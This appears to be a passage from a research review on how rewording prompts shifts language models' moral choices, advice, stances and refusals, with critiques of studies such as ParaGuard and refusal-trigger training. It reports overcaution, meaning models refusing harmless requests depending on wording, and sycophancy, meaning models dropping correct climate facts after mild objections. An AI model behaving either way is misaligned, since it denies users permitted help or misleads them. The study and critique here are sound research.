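Oh and Demberg checked the program that generated the scenarios and found that it did not balance the options between the two labels. About three-quarters of the time, Case 1 was the option that counts as favouring pets over humans, and the same was true for men over women and old over young. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to value pets above people, although it would have shown no preference if each kind of victim had appeared equally often under each label.

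With balanced scenarios, some models showed hardly any preferences. One version of OLMo, a small open model, chose Case 2 in 99% of 50,000 scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed more consistent preferences, but these differed substantially from those in the original study.

Oh and Demberg then reworded the balanced prompts for four open models. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of the valid answers from Llama 2 7B, between 36% and 39% from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 20% from Llama 3.1 70B. This is the cleanest comparison in this section because the two cases and the choice between them stay the same, so there is no reason for the answer to change.

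Some answers would have changed anyway, because the software drew them with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6). Putting different symbols between the parts of the prompt changed about 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, so sampling variation probably accounts for no more than that. Swapping which scenario carried which case number changed 37%, far too many to be chance. Only 12.6% of this model's answers were the same across all 16 versions of the prompt, though that is still far more than chance would produce, since 16 coin tosses would all agree only about once in 33,000 attempts. Some of the other versions may also not be equivalent. For example, one asks which case is better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving", which is arguably a different question.

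The 70B model was much more consistent on some values than others. For each value, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 scenarios in which the two groups differed only in that respect. They compared the model's answer to the original prompt with its answers to two reworded prompts with the different label sets. The three answers were not all the same in 16% of the scenarios that set humans against pets, 22% of those that set more lives against fewer, 59% of those about age and 70% of those about gender. Three coin tosses would not all match 75% of the time, so the model's answers on gender were close to random.

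When the choice was between humans and pets, most of the disagreement came from two of the seven changes: swapping the case numbers (54% of scenarios) and asking which case is better "for you" (31%). The other five each produced disagreement in less than 7% of scenarios, which suggests a real preference for saving people, though a few versions of the prompt can disrupt it. By contrast, a model with no good reason to save a man rather than a woman has to pick arbitrarily when the prompt forces a choice. Picking by case number is not obviously worse than picking at random, but it does mean that nobody should report the result as the model's view of men and women.

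Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in such dilemmas, but the data support the narrower claim that their answers are unstable mainly when the reasons on either side are weak or balanced. The models did well on simpler scenarios, in which one option killed people and the other spared them. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the rewording tests did not include GPT-4. The results still give experimenters a reason to balance labels and order.

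### Presenting the same policy as new or existing

A question can also present the same option as a new proposal or as an existing policy. Wynes, Shah and Milardović (2026) tested whether this changes chatbots' advice in *Large Language Models Exhibit Status Quo Bias in Climate-Relevant Advice*. In one pair of questions, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks about a new rule that would pause wind turbines during bird migration, reducing the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against the rule. When the pause is already a policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

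The researchers wrote 24 base scenarios, which combined four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. Each scenario set emissions against something else, such as biodiversity or consumer freedom. The size of the sacrifice rose from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and at each step the plan appeared both as new and as already in force. This made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. Another model sorted the 28,800 responses into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. On average, the chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

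The study also reports that the odds of a go-ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. Anthropocene's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) misreports this as chatbots being "7.5 times more likely" to recommend staying the course. The go-ahead rate roughly doubled, from 34% to 70%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the two average rates give an odds ratio of only about 4.5 ($\frac{0.70/0.30}{0.34/0.66}$). The published figure is probably higher because a statistical model compared similar scenarios with each other, and an odds ratio within scenarios is usually larger than one computed from overall averages.

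In close cases, it is reasonable to treat an existing policy somewhat differently from a new one, because people have adapted to it, repeal has its own drawbacks, and its side effects are better known. But if a chatbot accepted each plan up to a certain sacrifice and rejected it beyond that, the averages would put the limit at about 34% for a new plan and 70% for an existing one, even though the prompts were built so that only the framing varied. That gap seems large to attribute to the ordinary disruption of changing a policy.

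It is less certain that the chatbots were responding to the status quo as such. In the paired questions that ScholarPeer and Anthropocene describe, keeping things as they are also means doing nothing and answering "no":

| Question | Effect of answering "no" | Does anything change? |
|---|---|---|
| Should we introduce the pause? | No pause | No |
| Should we repeal the pause? | The pause stays | No |
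| Should we keep the pause? | The pause ends | Yes |

A model with no status quo bias but a strong tendency to answer "no" would reject both introducing a policy and repealing it, and so would appear to favor the status quo. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found this tendency in most of their models, so it could account for part of the gap between 34% and 70%. Asking whether to keep the policy would help to separate the two explanations. The method in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) would also help, because it doesn't use yes-or-no questions. It presents two options, labels one as the status quo, and then moves the label to the other. A model shows the bias if its choice follows the label.

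The consumer part of the Waterloo study is consistent with this suspicion. Requests for a recipe or a home heating system do not invite a "yes" or a "no", and the researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in the responses. But this does not confirm the suspicion, because those requests differ from the policy questions in many other ways.

### Adding facts and opinions about the asker

In the same study, chatbots asked for advice on buying a car were about four times as likely to recommend an electric one to a user whose previous car was electric. The researchers call this result tentative. Anthropocene mentions sycophancy as a possible explanation, but the recommendation may also be good advice, because someone who has owned an electric car probably has somewhere to charge it and knows whether the range is enough. The chatbots also recommended electric cars more often to users from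 regions where they are common, which tend to have more charging stations. A human adviser would consider both the user's previous car and their region.

A user's politics rarely help in the same way. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), for example, compares the environmental attitudes of 31 models and the behaviour they recommend. A user's politics may be relevant to what a model recommends that the person do, but not to how serious an environmental problem is. Some developers check for political bias by comparing a model's responses to matched requests from opposite sides.

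Users can also reveal their opinion through the grammar of a request. "Does the death penalty deter crime?" doesn't state an opinion, while "The death penalty deters crime" does. Tag questions such as "It deters crime, right?" fall between the two, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines their effect on 106 models. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared questions with assertions and found that models sided with the user more when the opinion was phrased as an assertion.

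A model can reasonably reply differently to an assertion than to a question. Someone who states a view may want help with an essay or just a conversation, and would find it tiresome to be told each time whether the view is correct. But any verdict the model does give should be the same in both cases. If it tells someone who asks that the evidence on deterrence is weak, it should not tell someone who says the evidence is strong that they are right. A study that counts agreement therefore needs to separate replies that endorse the claim from replies that don't judge it.

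The effect of adding arguments is even harder to judge. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) gave models contested claims, such as that charity helps the disadvantaged better than social security does, and then added arguments for or against them. The models agreed more after supporting arguments and disagreed more after opposing ones. Their answers to the original claims were highly consistent over repeated runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the shifts. Their answers hardly changed on claims about pornography and child abuse, which the study attributes to safety training.

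The study interprets the shifts as a sign of some sycophancy. But an argument is, at least on its face, a reason to change an answer, and a model that ignored every argument would be no better. Varying the quality of the arguments would be a better test. A model that shifts as far for a poor argument as for a good one is probably following the user, while one that shifts only for good arguments should not be called sycophantic.

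### Inviting the model to take a position

In their register-shift experiment, Liu and Ren put 104 questions, each worded five ways, to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. A neutral version asks for the model's "take". The others ask what experts generally hold, what the model's own position is, what range of opinions exists, and whether the model agrees with a user who finds the answer "fairly clear-cut".

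Two other language models labeled each sentence of a response as reporting facts or other people's views, expressing the speaker's own position, or filler. A label counted only if both models chose it. The score measures how much of the response was the model's own stance, and is the number of own-position sentences divided by the total number of own-position and reporting sentences. A response with three opinions and five reported facts would score 37.5%.

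Every model took more of a stance when asked for its own position than when asked about experts. The increase ranged from 9 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55 for Gemma 3 27B, the smallest model in the group. Size and general capability did not predict the increase, and Google's lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shifted by 38 points, about four times as much as the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking for the range of opinions suppressed the models' own views as much as asking about experts did. Liu and Ren infer that any wording that relieves the model of responsibility for the opinion has this effect, whether or not it mentions experts.

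Even under the neutral wording, most models devoted between 27% and 48% of the counted sentences to their own positions. They almost never marked these with phrases such as "I think", so a user could easily mistake them for neutral exposition. The confident user drew out nearly as much opinion as the explicit invitation did, and more from Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Qwen model. This suggests that a little confidence in the prompt can turn a balanced summary into an argument. It doesn't show that the models gave in to the user's view, because this user never says which answer is clear-cut.

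Users should mostly want this kind of shift in register. The exceptions are the 24 questions on settled academic facts, which Liu and Ren included as a control. They don't report results by type of question, so it is unknown whether the models' answers to these questions included opinions.

Agreement on the direction of the stance was low across the three wordings that permit one (the neutral version, the invitation and the confident user). Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.49, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite exceeded 0.4.

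This statistic doesn't show how many answers reversed. One judge model gave each response a single label of positive, negative, neutral or no stance. A balanced answer to the neutral wording and a supportive answer to the invitation therefore count as disagreement, even though the model has only done as the user asked. In one example with the confident user, GLM-5 responds to a question about expertise and policy by disagreeing that the issue is clear-cut. A judge might well record this as opposition to the original claim, although it is a view about how settled the question is. Each prompt had only one response, so the figure also includes sampling variation. Counting the answers that changed from positive to negative, with several responses per prompt, would show how common reversals are.

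### Disagreement over several turns

Models often change their answers when a user simply objects. University College London tested 15 models for a UNESCO report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, released at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, the models answered about 90% of straightforward climate questions correctly, but accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed correct answers, and eight in ten of the changes came at the first mild objection. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* treats "eight out of 10" as the share of all mild objections that succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of that size. This test differs from rewording because the model can see its own earlier answer as well as the user's objection.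 The earlier answer can make the model less likely to change its mind, while the objection can make it more likely to. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that could see its original answer tended to keep it, but this effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The model then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. An objection without any argument is at most weak evidence of an error, so the answer to a question of settled fact should stay the same. *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that, on short factual questions, such objections make models abandon correct answers and do not lead them to correct wrong ones. A model could therefore pass every rewording test, where each question starts a new conversation, and still abandon the same answer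 when a user objects.

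## Refusals that change with the wording

Rewording a question can also change whether a model answers at all. Someone who asks how to kill a process on their computer wants the same instructions as someone who asks how to stop one. If a model helps the second person but refuses the first, it has made a false refusal, which means it declined a harmless request. The first person can see that the model refused, but not that the refusal depended on one word.

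Most tests of false refusal count how many harmless prompts a model refuses. XSTest, the first dedicated benchmark, has 250 hand-written prompts that are safe but look unsafe, and OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Newer models refuse few of the older prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on prompts from ten public benchmarks and found the classic false-refusal sets close to saturated.

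A model with a low refusal rate can still be inconsistent. Suppose 100 harmless requests come in six wordings each, and a model refuses 30 of the 600 prompts, or 5%. It might refuse five requests in all six wordings, in which case rewording makes no difference. Or it might refuse 30 requests in just one wording each, so that 30% of the requests get contradictory decisions.

### How ParaGuard works

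Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a dataset called ParaGuard to separate these two cases. They drew 2,000 seed prompts at random from OR-Bench and two similar benchmarks, then generated five variants of each by swapping words, changing the register, softening or hardening keywords, or rewriting the whole request.

Each variant had to pass three filters. The first used a small model to turn sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for sentences with similar meanings. The similarity between variant and seed had to be at least 0.60, where 1 is the maximum. The second removed trivial edits by capping character overlap at 0.90. The third combined three moderation models into a safety score that had to be between 0.30 and 0.70. The results cover 10,724 prompts. If these include all the seeds, about 8,700 of the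 10,000 variants passed.

The researchers put each prompt to nine models once, with randomness switched off, and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't". For every refused prompt $r$, they searched for the five accepted prompts $a$ with the most similar embeddings, and scored each pair:

$$CS(a,r) = 0.4\,\text{Drift} + 0.1\,\text{ProbShift} + 0.5\,\Delta\text{PPL}.$$

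Drift is the average difference between the embeddings of the two prompts' tokens. ProbShift is the difference in the probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens. ΔPPL is the difference in perplexity, which measures how improbable a whole prompt is under the model, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Confusion Index of a refused prompt is its average score over the five neighbours:

$$CI(r) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a} CS(a,r).$$

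The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index across refused prompts.

| Model | Prompts refused | Average Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% | 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% | 0.038 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.70% | 0.040 |
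| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% | 0.034 |

The two Mistral models refuse almost equally often, but about 204 of Mistral 7B's 499 refusals reach the 0.75 threshold, compared with 107 of Mistral Nemo's 517. Only two of Qwen 3 8B's 500 refusals do. Anonto and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses and how consistently it refuses are separate properties. The example of the 600 prompts shows that this is true, but the Confusion Rate is a doubtful measure of consistency.

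### What the Confusion Rate measures

All three parts of the score are differences, so the score rises as a refused prompt and its accepted neighbours become less alike. A model that refused one prompt and accepted a near copy of it would be clearly inconsistent, yet the pair would score close to zero. Anonto and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the model processes equivalent prompts in different ways. That interpretation holds only if the neighbours are equivalent, which the design does not ensure.

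The search covers every accepted prompt in the dataset and sets no minimum similarity. Each seed has at most six versions, counting the seed itself. If a model refuses two of them, at most four remain, so at least one of the five neighbours must come from another request. If it refuses all six, it is perfectly consistent on that request, but all five neighbours come from other requests, so its Confusion Rate can still be high. This must happen often with Llama 2 13B, which refuses most of the dataset.

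Even versions of the same seed may differ in meaning, because a similarity of 0.60 is a loose requirement. "How do I tell whether a mushroom is poisonous?" and "Which mushrooms are the most poisonous?" could plausibly pass, and there might be a safety reason to treat them differently. Faghih and colleagues, by contrast, used a classifier to check that each version of a question implied the other. The third filter removes both clearly safe and clearly unsafe prompts and keeps those the moderation models rate as ambiguous. The remaining prompts aren't necessarily harmless, so some of the refusals may be defensible.

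The gap between the Mistral models also depends on the threshold. Their average indices differ by only 0.022, about half a standard deviation, but at a threshold of 0.75 one model's Confusion Rate is twice the other's. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a threshold of 0.70 would give rates of about 83% and 65%. The scores also come from each model's own embeddings and probabilities, so 0.75 may not mean the same thing for different models.

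A further claim is that Mistral 7B's Confusion Rate is highest when it refuses low-risk paraphrases that are close to accepted prompts. The rate was 59% for close paraphrases with low risk and high character overlap, and 28% for those with high risk and low overlap. But it was 27% for those with low risk and low overlap, which suggests that overlap matters here and risk does not. These groups contain only about 32, 18 and 11 refusals, too few to conclude much.

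Detecting refusals by keyword is a smaller problem. A helpful answer can contain "can't", and a polite refusal may contain none of the keywords. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends the method for XSTest, where earlier researchers had checked it against human labels, but notes that it depends on stock phrasing. Older models do use stock phrases, and according to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's refusals without an explanation were identical, while newer models vary their wording more. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared a stricter phrase detector with a panel of three judge models on 150 prompts. The two agreed on 97.3% of them, and all four errors were hedged refusals that the detector missed. Keywords are therefore probably adequate for Llama 2, and less so for OpenAI's o3, which ParaGuard's researchers also tested.

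The safety template could matter more. Every ParaGuard prompt sat inside a fixed safety instruction, so an ordinary user would not see the 62.2% rate for Llama 2 13B. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 prompts about protein design under four system-prompt conditions. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three, mostly because of one instruction that told the model to refuse when in doubt. A template can therefore change how much a model refuses, and it may not affect every wording equally.

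The share of requests that a model answers in some versions and refuses in others would be a simpler measure and would avoid several of these problems, but it can't be calculated from the published totals. Mistral 7B's 499 refusals could come from as few as about 83 requests that it refuses in every version, or from 499 requests (25% of the seeds) that it refuses in only one version.

### How often a refusal changes by chance

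ParaGuard also has only one answer per prompt. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals change when the wording stays the same. Each of four open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws). Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label.

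Sampling variation at a fixed setting explains only part of this. When models answered each prompt five times at temperature 1.0, the labels were mixed for 13–24% of prompts, and at temperature 0 they were mixed for 5–12%. Treating partial help as a separate label also accounts for some of the changes. The average across models falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance.

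Even at temperature 0, where one might expect no changes, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware. The judge also added some noise, giving mixed labels to nine of the 154 Qwen prompts with five identical responses.

Temperature makes a large difference to a test that asks each prompt only once. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of five for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. If ParaGuard's labels had an error rate of 1.3%, about 140 prompts would be affected, which is negligible next to Llama 2 13B's 6,670 refusals but more than a quarter of the number that Mistral 7B refused. The true error rate could well be higher, because ParaGuard deliberately selects ambiguous prompts and Larsen found the most instability where the harm is debatable. Larsen found that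 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of 15 prompts about self-harm.

When a model's answers vary randomly, asking each wording once can produce contradictory answers even if the wording has no effect, as with stances on disputed questions. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, which matched the majority decision across all 20 settings for 95% of prompts, or ten, which matched it for 98%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that three or fewer answers cannot rule out harmful responses, which were found at every temperature. But these numbers are for finding a model's usual decision on one prompt, and comparing two wordings takes far more answers. To detect reliably that a model refuses one wording 30% of the time and another 50%, a researcher needs about 90 answers to each. Studies can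 use fewer answers per wording if they average over many requests.

### Wording effects beyond chance

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, used this averaging approach on eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They selected harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused, replaced one word with a synonym, and collected ten answers per prompt. A separate judge checked that the meaning stayed the same. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers replaced a word that had little influence on the model, the rate changed by at most 2 points.

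This control is important because prompts chosen for being refused will tend to be refused less often on a second attempt, even if nothing changes. The control replacements had only a small effect, so this tendency explains little of the drop. The study is therefore better evidence than ParaGuard that wording itself changes refusals. But the researchers picked words they expected to matter, so an ordinary rewording would probably have a smaller effect. Models are probably sensitive to wording partly because refusal training can teach them to rely on cues unrelated to the content, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds.

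The wording of background information can also affect refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added an explanation that the user was a lawyer to 200 legitimate legal requests. Apertus, a small model, refused 34 requests with the original explanation and 57 with a paraphrase of it, while a Llama model's totals differed by only one. Both versions led to far more refusals than no explanation, so the study attributes the overall increase to the claim of authority. That seems right, but the phrasing clearly mattered too for Apertus.

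### Tests on frontier models

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) is the closest test on leading commercial models. It used 300 requests, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. Consistency was 87–89% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and 75% for GPT-5.2. The paper doesn't define this measure, but the figures match the share of requests for which every wording got the same decision. GPT-5.2 made mixed decisions on 75 of the 300, and the Claude models on 32 to 38.

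These figures are weak evidence about false refusals. The models answered nearly all the borderline requests. They were least predictable on the "likely harmful" ones, refusing about 57% of them, so many of the mixed decisions probably concern requests that a model might rightly refuse. The design also doesn't separate the effect of wording from chance. Three answers can only give a refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the design itself explains why Gondil finds almost no requests with a rate between 40% and 60%, which Gondil takes as evidence that models are rarely undecided.

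Weidener and colleagues asked 19 models the same protein design questions five times each. On the harmless questions, refusal rates ranged from 0% for several models to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6. They acknowledge that, without testing paraphrases, they can't rule out a reaction to keywords. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5, to write fallacious arguments. Refusals by GPT-5.5 and a Claude model depended more on how a request was framed than on the claim in question, but the framings changed the task, so they were not paraphrases. No published study appears to have tested current frontier models on carefully checked paraphrases of harmless requests and collected several answers to each.

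Such a study would need to record more than whether the model refused. In *RefusalBench*, 15.8% of all responses gave partial help with caveats or omissions, which a yes-or-no count would treat as full answers. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four models with versions whose refusal mechanism had been removed, using false-refusal prompts in six languages. Safety training reduced usefulness more in most other languages than in English, but on XSTest and OR-Bench refusals explained little of that difference. When both versions answered, the judge's preferences depended mostly on how practical and complete the information was. A rewording could likewise make an answer less practical or complete without changing the refusal rate.

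## Whether safety tuning causes the instability

To look for a link between training and inconsistency, some researchers compare a base model with the assistant its developer built from it. Others train copies of one model on slightly different data and compare their behavior. The second method gives much better evidence about causes, but most of these experiments study refusals of harmless requests, and they rarely report how the models respond when the same request is reworded.

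### Models before and after tuning

Moore and colleagues tested base versions of most of their chat models. For Llama 3 70B, average inconsistency across related questions on a topic rose by about 60% after tuning, from 0.12 to 0.19.

The two models differed more in the range of their scores than in these averages. The base model's scores ran from 0.07 on its most consistent topic to 0.20 on its least consistent one, while the tuned model's ran from 0 to 0.45. Tuning seems to have made Llama 3 less consistent on some topics, such as euthanasia, where its score rose from about 0.2 to about 0.4, and more consistent on others, such as women's rights, where its score fell from about 0.1 to 0. It also made the model's range more like that of people, whose scores ran from 0 to 0.44.

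Part of the increase may be harmless, since related questions can deserve different answers and a tuned model may be better at telling them apart. Paraphrases are a cleaner test because they should get the same answer. On these, every tuned model except Llama 3 was less consistent than its base version. The paper contradicts itself on Llama 3. It describes the tuned model as about 33% "less" consistent than its base model, but in a sentence that contrasts it with all the others, and a chart caption names it as the exception to the rule that base models are more consistent. "Less" is probably a mistake for "more", which would mean that tuning made one of the newest models in the study more consistent on paraphrases.

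Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without tuning, and on that basis they trace the preference for inaction and the lean towards "no" to tuning. People don't share the lean towards "no", which fits this conclusion, because a habit people lack is less likely to come from text they wrote. An older study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024), similarly found that three biases known from psychology were stronger in instruction-tuned models. One was the decoy effect, in which an inferior third option changes the choice between the other two.

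None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety tuning. A tuned model has also learned to follow instructions, write in a certain style and give answers that raters like, and any of these could affect how it responds to a rewording. Moore and colleagues could not investigate the cause further because the developers had not published their tuning data.

Greater confidence may also explain part of the gap, because the same reversal produces a higher divergence score in a more confident model. Suppose a model supports a position with a probability of two-thirds on half of the related questions and one-third on the other half. Its preferred answers are as inconsistent as possible, yet it scores only about 0.12 on the scale that Moore and colleagues use, the same as the average for base Llama 3. The base model could therefore reverse often despite its low score, and the published averages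 don't show whether it does.

A base model can also look consistent because it tends to pick the first option whatever the question says, so rewording the question hardly changes its answers. Moore and colleagues report this bias in Llama 2 7B and other small models but not in the large ones, so comparing the base and tuned versions of the large models is more informative. Counting reversals in both versions of each model would be a simple way to check how much of the gap is real.

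### Training a model to refuse

Experiments on refusals avoid the problem of unknown training data because the researchers choose the data themselves. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that most parts of a harmful request are harmless. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video may include the phrase "Can you help me" and mention creating a video and endorsing a product. When a model is trained to refuse the whole request, it may learn to associate these harmless parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers, with refusing.

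To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o then reworded each one at three levels. The first level keeps every entity, event and action, as an ordinary paraphrase does. The second may drop one of them, and the third may drop any number.

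The training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j),$$

where $x_h$ is a harmful request with a refusal $y_r$ as its target, $x_b$ is a harmless request with a helpful answer $y_a$, and $\ell$ is larger the less probable the target is under the model. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the refusals count. At $\alpha = 1$ the model learns only from refusals.

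The researchers applied this to an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B that had rarely refused anything. It then refused the following shares of harmless requests:

| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals and helpful answers ($\alpha = 0.2$) | Refusals only ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger as extracted | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
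| Several elements may be missing | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The experiment leaves little doubt that refusal training can cause false refusals, and that they are most common for requests that resemble the harmful training examples. It provides less evidence about consistency. After training, paraphrasing the triggers changed the overall refusal rate by less than one percentage point, but that rate can stay nearly the same even if many individual decisions reverse. Before training, at most 7% of the requests could have received different decisions in the original wording and the paraphrase. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 58%, and Xue and colleagues don't report it. At $\alpha = 1$ the model refuses everything, so its decisions are the same for both wordings.

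They also examined the internal representations of a Llama 2 model after similar training. The harmless questions it refused had representations closer to those of the triggers than the questions it answered did. This is only a correlation, but it fits the explanation that the model generalizes from the harmless parts.

The training was much cruder than a commercial developer's. When the harmless data came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, the trained Llama 3 model refused 96% of the school-level maths problems in GSM8K. Commercial assistants routinely solve such problems, so the experiment probably exaggerates any effect their training has.

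Xue and colleagues then replaced the roughly 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 based on the triggers, each with a helpful answer. Refusals of maths problems fell to 1%, and refusals on Koala, a set of ordinary user questions, fell from 57% to 21%. However, the model also complied with 8% of the harmful requests in a safety test called SORRY-Bench, up from 1.4%. None of the refusal rates in this experiment ended up below its level before training, although the researchers write that their method achieves this. The Koala rate, for example, had been 5%. Still, the size of the improvement supports their account of the cause, since a few hundred examples aimed at the triggers reduced refusals far more than thousands of general ones.

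### Changing what a refusal looks like

*Refuse without Refusal* kept the requests the same and varied the refusals. In most safety datasets, a refusal opens with a stock statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives a reason. The study trained copies of four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, with refusals that contained both parts, only the statement, or only the reason.

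Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest after training on full refusals, which contain a statement and a reason, 48% after training on statements alone and 71% after training on reasons alone. The figures for Mistral 7B were 49%, 56% and 75%. The models trained on reasons alone were almost as safe as the others. On one set of harmful prompts, Llama complied with 2% of requests whether it was trained on full refusals or on reasons alone. On another set, it complied with 2% after training on full refusals and 6% after training on reasons alone.

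Llama also answered more of the harmless prompts when the researchers moved the statement from the beginning of the refusal to the end (60% instead of 39%). Reasons worked better when they named the action in the request (80%) than when they referred only to "such a request" (66%).

A repeated opening of any kind seems to make the model rely more on superficial features of the prompt, so an apology at the start probably does more than teach the model to apologize. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusing, before every reason, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, almost as few as with the stock refusal. It answered more of them (55%) when the refusal statement varied among fifteen versions than when it was fixed.

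To see which features these were, the researchers measured how much each word of a prompt affected the model's uncertainty about how to begin its answer. They sorted the results for 79 XSTest prompts by hand. In the Llama model trained on full refusals, the influential words mostly sounded risky (61%) or had little meaning (30%). In the model trained on reasons, the influential words carried the meaning of the prompt in all but one case.

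In another experiment, they added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training answers whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, compared with 88% after training on reasons alone. For "steal", the share fell from 64% to 52%. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when they targeted any of the other four words, so most of that drop has little to do with "money". With 50 prompts per word, no single result is conclusive. But for each of the five words, the model trained to target that word answered the fewest prompts, which would happen by chance about once in 3,000 tries.

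The effect doesn't require training. The researchers put five example conversations, two of them about harmful requests, in the prompt of the base Llama model. The model answered 81% of the harmless XSTest prompts when those examples gave only reasons and 52% when they also contained the statement.

Like Xue and colleagues, these researchers don't report how often a model refuses one wording of a request and answers another. In Zhang and colleagues' synonym test, however, replacing one influential word made refusals less frequent. The combined argument is that refusal training makes models rely on particular words, so changing those words changes their decisions. Each half of this argument has experimental support, but from different models. Repeating the synonym test on models trained with and without the stock statements would test both halves together.

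### Proposed mechanisms

Surface cues and formulaic openings are the best-supported explanations for refusals that depend on wording. Formulaic openings appear to cause these refusals by making the model rely more on surface cues.

Conflicting goals are another possible cause. Developers reward a model both for helping and for avoiding harm, so a borderline request may be answered or refused depending on small changes in wording. Xue and colleagues provide evidence that the goals compete. When they made the harmless training examples less similar to the triggers, the model complied with fewer harmful requests, but its refusals of ordinary questions rose from 21% to 55% or more. This shows a trade-off in average behaviour, but not that the conflict makes individual decisions unstable. A researcher could test for that instability by varying $\alpha$ and measuring how often paraphrases of the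 same request get different decisions.

The last candidate, learned neutrality, applies mainly to contested questions. A model may learn from its raters to withhold its opinion, but only on questions that resemble those where they rewarded restraint. This would explain why Liu and Ren found more opinion in responses to some wordings than to others. Their experiment compares wordings, not stages of training, so it cannot show whether the model learned this from raters. Learned neutrality could also make a model more stable, because a model that declines every question about euthanasia gives the same stance every time.

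The best-tested mechanisms thus concern whether a model answers, and applying them to which side it takes is a considerable extrapolation. A risky word may well trigger a refusal without influencing the model's opinion of a tax.

### Evidence against a general effect

Many heavily tuned models do well in rewording tests, including Moore and colleagues' large chat models and the Claude and GPT models in the trading simulation. This suggests that safety tuning doesn't generally make models unstable. In Ganesh and colleagues' medical example, the tuned version of Llama 3 8B was also more consistent than the base version, though it kept giving the wrong answer.

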